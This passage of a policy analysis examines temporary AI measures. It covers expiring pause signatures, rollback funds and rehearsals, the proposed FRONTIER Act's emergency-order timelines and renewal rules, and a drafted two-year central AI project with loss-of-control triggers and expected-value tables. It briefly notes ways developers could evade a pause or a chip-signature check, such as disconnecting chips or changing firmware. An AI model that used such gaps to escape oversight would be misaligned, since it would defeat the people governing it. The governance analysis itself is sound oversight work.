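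Requiring all three bodies to sign before the chips can run makes the pause easy to start and hard to end, because any one body can refuse to sign again after the two years are over. The pause itself could instead require signatures that each expire after 30 days. It would then end by itself if nobody renewed it, but a developer could escape it by disconnecting its chips from the network so that the order never arrived. Someone who fears misalignment more than other AI risks may find that gap unacceptable.

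Whoever controls the chips' internal software may have more power than any of the signatories. An update to that software can change which signatures a chip accepts, so a manufacturer, or the government that regulates it, could bypass the three bodies. Those bodies would need to approve software updates as well as licenses, and they would need a way to inspect the updates, which few international bodies could do today.

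### What makes a promise of rollback credible

Rolling back a program takes money just when the program has lost its budget. US nuclear regulators require the owners of power reactors to set aside money for dismantling them while the reactors are still operating. An AI law could similarly require a fund to pay for deletion, outside inspection and staff salaries after the expiry date. Legislators can fairly easily divert money held in the general budget, so an independent trustee should hold the fund. The sum would be small for a reporting rule but could be very large for a central project. If the project's founders were unwilling to set the money aside at the start, that would be a warning that they may not take the end date seriously.

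A named body outside the operator should carry out the rollback or confirm it. The NSA's inspector general had to rely on the agency's own list of databases but still found material the agency had missed, so even a limited check is useful. For an AI safeguard, the body should be able to search every system, including backups and employees' files, and should publish its findings. It also needs to know what to preserve, so that evidence isn't lost, as happened after the US chemical security program lapsed.

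The operator should rehearse the rollback before the measure has been running for long. For monitoring, the outside body could plant marked dummy records among the real ones, order their deletion and then look for them. This test might well have exposed the NSA's mistaken assumption about its automatic settings. For an access restriction, the developer could open the model to a random sample of refused applicants for a month. This would show whether the technical switch works and whether the refusals had prevented any harm. For a central project, a separate team could try to run the model on another cluster without help from the project's staff. If the team failed, the partners would know that their right to a copy of the weights was of little use.

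A rehearsal is weaker evidence than a real rollback, because the operator knows it will get the system back. The operator will also pass more easily if it has had months to prepare, so the outside body should set the date at short notice. Failure should also have a consequence, such as barring a monitoring office that can't find and delete the dummy records from collecting new ones until it can.

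### What rollback cannot remove

Some of what a measure leaves behind is permanent. A drafter can only reduce it in advance.

| What remains for good | What would limit it |
|---|---|
| Reports that agencies have already circulated | A link from each report to the data behind it, so that readers can learn of errors |
| What analysts know about particular companies | Few people with access to named data, and a waiting period before they join a competitor |
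| Stolen copies of data or weights | Collecting less, and keeping fewer copies |
| Approved users' head start and outsiders' lost experience | A short first stage, open to anyone who meets a published standard |
| Rival laboratories that closed when a central project absorbed them | At least one independent laboratory outside the project |
| Scientific discoveries the project made in secret | Publication of safety research on a fixed schedule |

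What remains after a measure ends sets a minimum for r. This minimum is low for a duty to report large training runs, particularly if the office holds only totals. It is higher for a trusted-access list, and rises with every month that competitors stay off the list. It is probably highest for a central project, because rebuilding the laboratories it absorbed could take years while its own models kept improving. If the project's founders expect a third or more of the harm to outlast it, then under the original numbers they have no reason to rely on an end date, however well drafted.

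## Worked example: testing an AI emergency order and drafting a central project with an end date

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. Each order would expire within months unless the Secretary replaced or renewed it, but the power to issue orders would have no end date.

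### How an emergency order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before issuing a final order against such a model, the Secretary must find that its development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

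An order can stop a whole training program or only one use of a model, and it can target particular people or categories of people. By default, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
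| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for the Secretary's decision after a hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 225, 315, 405 | The first, second and third renewals run out |

If the developer asks for a hearing early, the provisional order lapses sooner, seven days after the Secretary's decision. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

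### Default, renewal and evidence

An order ends by default, which is right for a power this strong. But the Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, as often as needed. Suspending a model for a full year would take five decisions (a provisional order, a final order and three renewals), all made by the Secretary. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but does not need that person's agreement, and Congress receives copies but has no vote.

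Suppose a final order is mistaken and the Secretary has a 70% chance of renewing it each time it expires. The 70% is an assumption, taken from the middle of the range for temporary security powers. The order would then last 345 days on average, unless a court intervened. By comparison, the June order against Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

Each renewal needs a written finding based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". This is stricter than the rule for the national emergency of 2001, which presidents continue each year with a short notice. But the bill's definition of imminent catastrophic risk weakens the requirement. The risk must be "present or impending", but a catastrophic risk is only a "foreseeable and material" chance of disaster. Read literally, the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could help someone build a weapon in March can still do so in June,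 so the Secretary could make the same finding every 90 days for as long as the model exists.

The bill also requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for doing one, and nothing requires the Secretary to publish any.

Courts would get involved late, because a developer cannot challenge a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final one replaces it. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence", but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Once someone sues over a final order, a federal court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. An order like the one against Fable 5 could begin and end without any judge considering its merits.

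Still, the developer would know much more than Anthropic did in June. Every order must describe the dangerous acts or circumstances, state the criteria for lifting the order, and name any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once those criteria are met, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's request to rescind it. These duties partly address the criticism in *The Law of Stop* that rules for stopping AI neglect reopening.

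A useful order could also lapse by accident. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can renew a final order only before it lapses. A second provisional order against the same activity needs "materially different" facts. If officials miss a deadline by a day, they can't restore the restriction on the old evidence, and the developer could publish the model's weights immediately. A ten-day grace period, available once per order, would prevent this with little downside.

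### What a lapse would undo

When an order lapses, the developer may use and sell the model again. The bill has no schedule for deleting the information officials collected while the order was in force, and it does not limit who in government may keep studying the model's weaknesses. It also does not address the head start that rivals gain during a suspension.

The Secretary can stop one developer while leaving alone a competitor with an equally capable model. A court might find unexplained favoritism arbitrary, but only after the final order. Requiring the Secretary to apply the same test to every comparable model, or explain why not, would guard against this earlier.

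The bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The June order rested on export controls, and a future one could cite foreign access or national security without mentioning catastrophe. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so Section 8 offers little protection against officials who concentrate power by using AI themselves.

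The limits on state law have no end date either. Section 9 would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the section targets the frontier safety laws that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would also have covered. The July bill covers fewer state laws but drops the draft's three-year limit.

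### Capacity and status

The bill gives the new office many duties but provides no money for them. The Under Secretary's post appears only in the definitions, under which the Secretary appoints the holder. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary must write rules on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing outside verifiers, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Developers' fees cover only the cost of a register. By contrast, the June draft authorized $100 million a year for the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

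A lack of staff would weaken the hedge against both kinds of error. If the office never publishes test methods, the duty to carry out a technical assessment never takes effect, and the Secretary could renew a mistaken order on weak evidence. An overworked office is also more likely to miss the day 45 deadline and let a justified order lapse.

The Secretary would also receive more information about some developers than others. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verifier. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, but the bill gives officials no general power to demand their documents or question their staff. The Secretary does not have to act on any of this information.

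Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. These milder, earlier measures would be easier to reverse than a shutdown. But they would rest on a lower standard of danger, which officials could meet at every renewal, so such a power would need a firmer end date than section 8 has.

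The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena. It began with five co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) and had 11 by mid-November. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, Politico reported. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the revised version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

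Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress meets, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026).

Section 8 will also compete with other proposed laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If both passed, a developer could argue that section 8 blocks the Secretary's power unless Lieu's act expressly refers to section 8. The law firm also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency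 exists. The pause would end once the agency was created, but that would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

Two additions would improve section 8 most. After the second renewal, the Secretary should have to prove to a court that the danger continues. A court has to rule one way or the other, whereas if renewal required a vote in Congress, deadlock could end a justified order. The power itself should also expire after, say, three years, with existing orders lasting at most 90 days longer. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophic attack could accept the court's role and still reject the expiry date.

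### Terms for a two-year central project

After an emergency order ends, the world can largely go back to how it was, because the order only stops something. The terms of a central project have to do more, because what the project builds still exists when it ends. Suppose the United States and three partner countries that supply chips set up a joint laboratory for two years. The numbers in the draft below are illustrative.

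**Step 1: purpose.** The founding law limits the project to training models above 10²⁷ operations at one secure site and testing them for loss of control before anyone else uses them. It bars police, intelligence, military and political campaign use. At least one private laboratory keeps a license to train above that threshold under the same security rules. Licensing a rival gives up some of the benefit of ending the race, but the rival will still exist if the project goes wrong.

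The law also rules out renewal if model weights are stolen or if the project refuses to let outside testers examine a finished model within 30 days. If the founders won't agree to the ban on military use, they have learned early that the project has a second purpose and probably won't end after two years.

**Step 2 sets the default.** The power to train ends 24 months after the first training run begins or 36 months after the law passes, whichever comes first, so a slow start can't postpone the end date indefinitely. For the next six months, the project only stores and tests its models. Its partners own most of the chips and lease them to the project until the power to train ends. If nobody acts, both that power and the leases expire.

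**Step 3: renewal.** An outside reviewer reports by month 18. By month 22, each chamber of Congress must hold a final vote on a separate renewal bill, which needs 60 percent to pass. Two of the three partners must also agree. A later Congress could repeal the 60 percent rule by simple majority, but it can't sign a lease for another country. The law allows one renewal, for 12 months, after which the founders need a new agreement.

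**Step 4: triggers.** Some events should not wait for month 18.

| Event | Who can report it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies model weights without permission | Staff or any partner's inspectors | Training stops until the reviewer reports |
| Officials use a model for a barred purpose | Staff or outside testers | Training stops, and the reviewer publishes the case within 30 days |
| Testers get working weapon instructions from a model | Outside testers | The model stays inside the project until it passes a new test |
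| The project's models do over a quarter of its research | The reviewer, from work logs | Talks on renewal or closure begin at once |

The last event is the hardest to measure and may matter most, because once a project can improve its own models, it soon needs its partners less.

**Step 5: transition.** Officials facing an end date could start a six-month training run in month 23 and then ask for more time to finish it. The law therefore bars any run that the project has scheduled to end after month 24. Open inquiries, release bans and confidentiality duties get the same limits as in the AI statute sketched earlier.

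**Step 6 is to plan the rollback.** Every month the project pays a fixed share of its budget to an independent trustee, who spends the money only on closing the project. Five custodians from different countries hold the keys to the stored weights, and any three of them together can unlock the weights. An outside team rehearses the closure at month 12. When the project ends, the partners take back their chips, staff may work for any competitor, and the audit offices of two partner countries certify the closure.

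### Numbers for a weak and a strong draft

The earlier model can give a rough estimate of what these terms are worth. All of its inputs are assumed, including the original stakes (even odds of 10 or −30), s, e, and r, the share of harm that outlasts the project.

The weak draft has a two-year end date and little else. Congress can renew it by simple majority in any bill, and the operator reviews itself. This draft gets s = 0.9, e = 0.05 and r = 0.5. The strong draft has all six steps and gets s = 0.4, e = 0.15 and r = 0.2. Its s of 0.4 is generous, because the record of security powers supports a higher value.

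| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Permanent project | −10 |
| Weak draft | −9.5 |
| Strong draft | −3.55 |
| No project | 0 |

An end date alone adds little value. The strong draft removes almost two-thirds of the expected loss, but with these stakes it is still worse than no project. Founders would need to be about 65 percent confident that the project is good for the strong draft to be better than doing nothing, compared with 75 percent for the weak draft or a permanent project.

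People who mainly fear an uncontrolled race might prefer to swap the stakes. The permanent project then scores 10, the weak draft 9.5 and the strong draft 10.15. For them, even the strong draft gains almost nothing over the permanent project, and their main disagreement with skeptics is over the stakes.

The next table gives each clause's assumed effect, what the clause adds to the weak draft on its own, and what the strong draft loses without it.

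| Clause | Assumed effect | Added to the weak draft | Removed from the strong draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip leases and partner consent | s falls by 0.25, e rises by 0.08 | +1.48 | −2.60 |
| 60 percent vote on a separate bill | s falls by 0.15, e rises by 0.07 | +0.78 | −1.45 |
| Outside reviewer and triggers | s falls by 0.10 | +0.75 | −1.20 |
| Guaranteed vote | e falls by 0.05 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
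| Rollback plan | r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | +0.45 | −2.70 |

Rollback makes the largest difference to the strong draft and very little to the weak one, because a plan for closing the project helps only if the project closes. The chip leases make nearly as much difference to the strong draft and the most to the weak one. A drafter should therefore ask for the leases first and the rollback plan second. But the leases restrain the project only while it needs its partners' chips. If it can buy its own by month 18, the strong draft falls to −6.15.

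The scores also leave out lasting damage during the first two years. A 5 percent chance of losing 60 points that way would lower either draft's score by another 3 points. Of the terms above, the outside laboratory, the ban on other uses and the divided keys do the most to guard against such damage.

### A checklist for temporary AI measures

| Question | Sign that the measure fails |
|---|---|
| Does the power itself expire? | Only the orders have dates |
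| Who decides on renewal? | The official who issued the order also signs the renewal |
| What result would end it? | Supporters propose an extension before the evaluation is out |
| Can the reviewer see original evidence? | Every figure in the review comes from the operator |
| Will legislators vote on renewal alone? | The renewal turns up in a defense or spending bill |
| Could a useful measure lapse by accident? | One missed deadline ends it, and officials can't restore it on the same facts |
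| Do orders stop soon after the law does? | Officials issue long orders in the final month |
| Can officials use another law instead? | The same restriction returns under a different statute |
| Has anyone rehearsed the rollback? | The operator certifies its own deletion, and no money is set aside |
| Could the first term do lasting harm? | By the first review, the people under review control the reviewers or the evidence |
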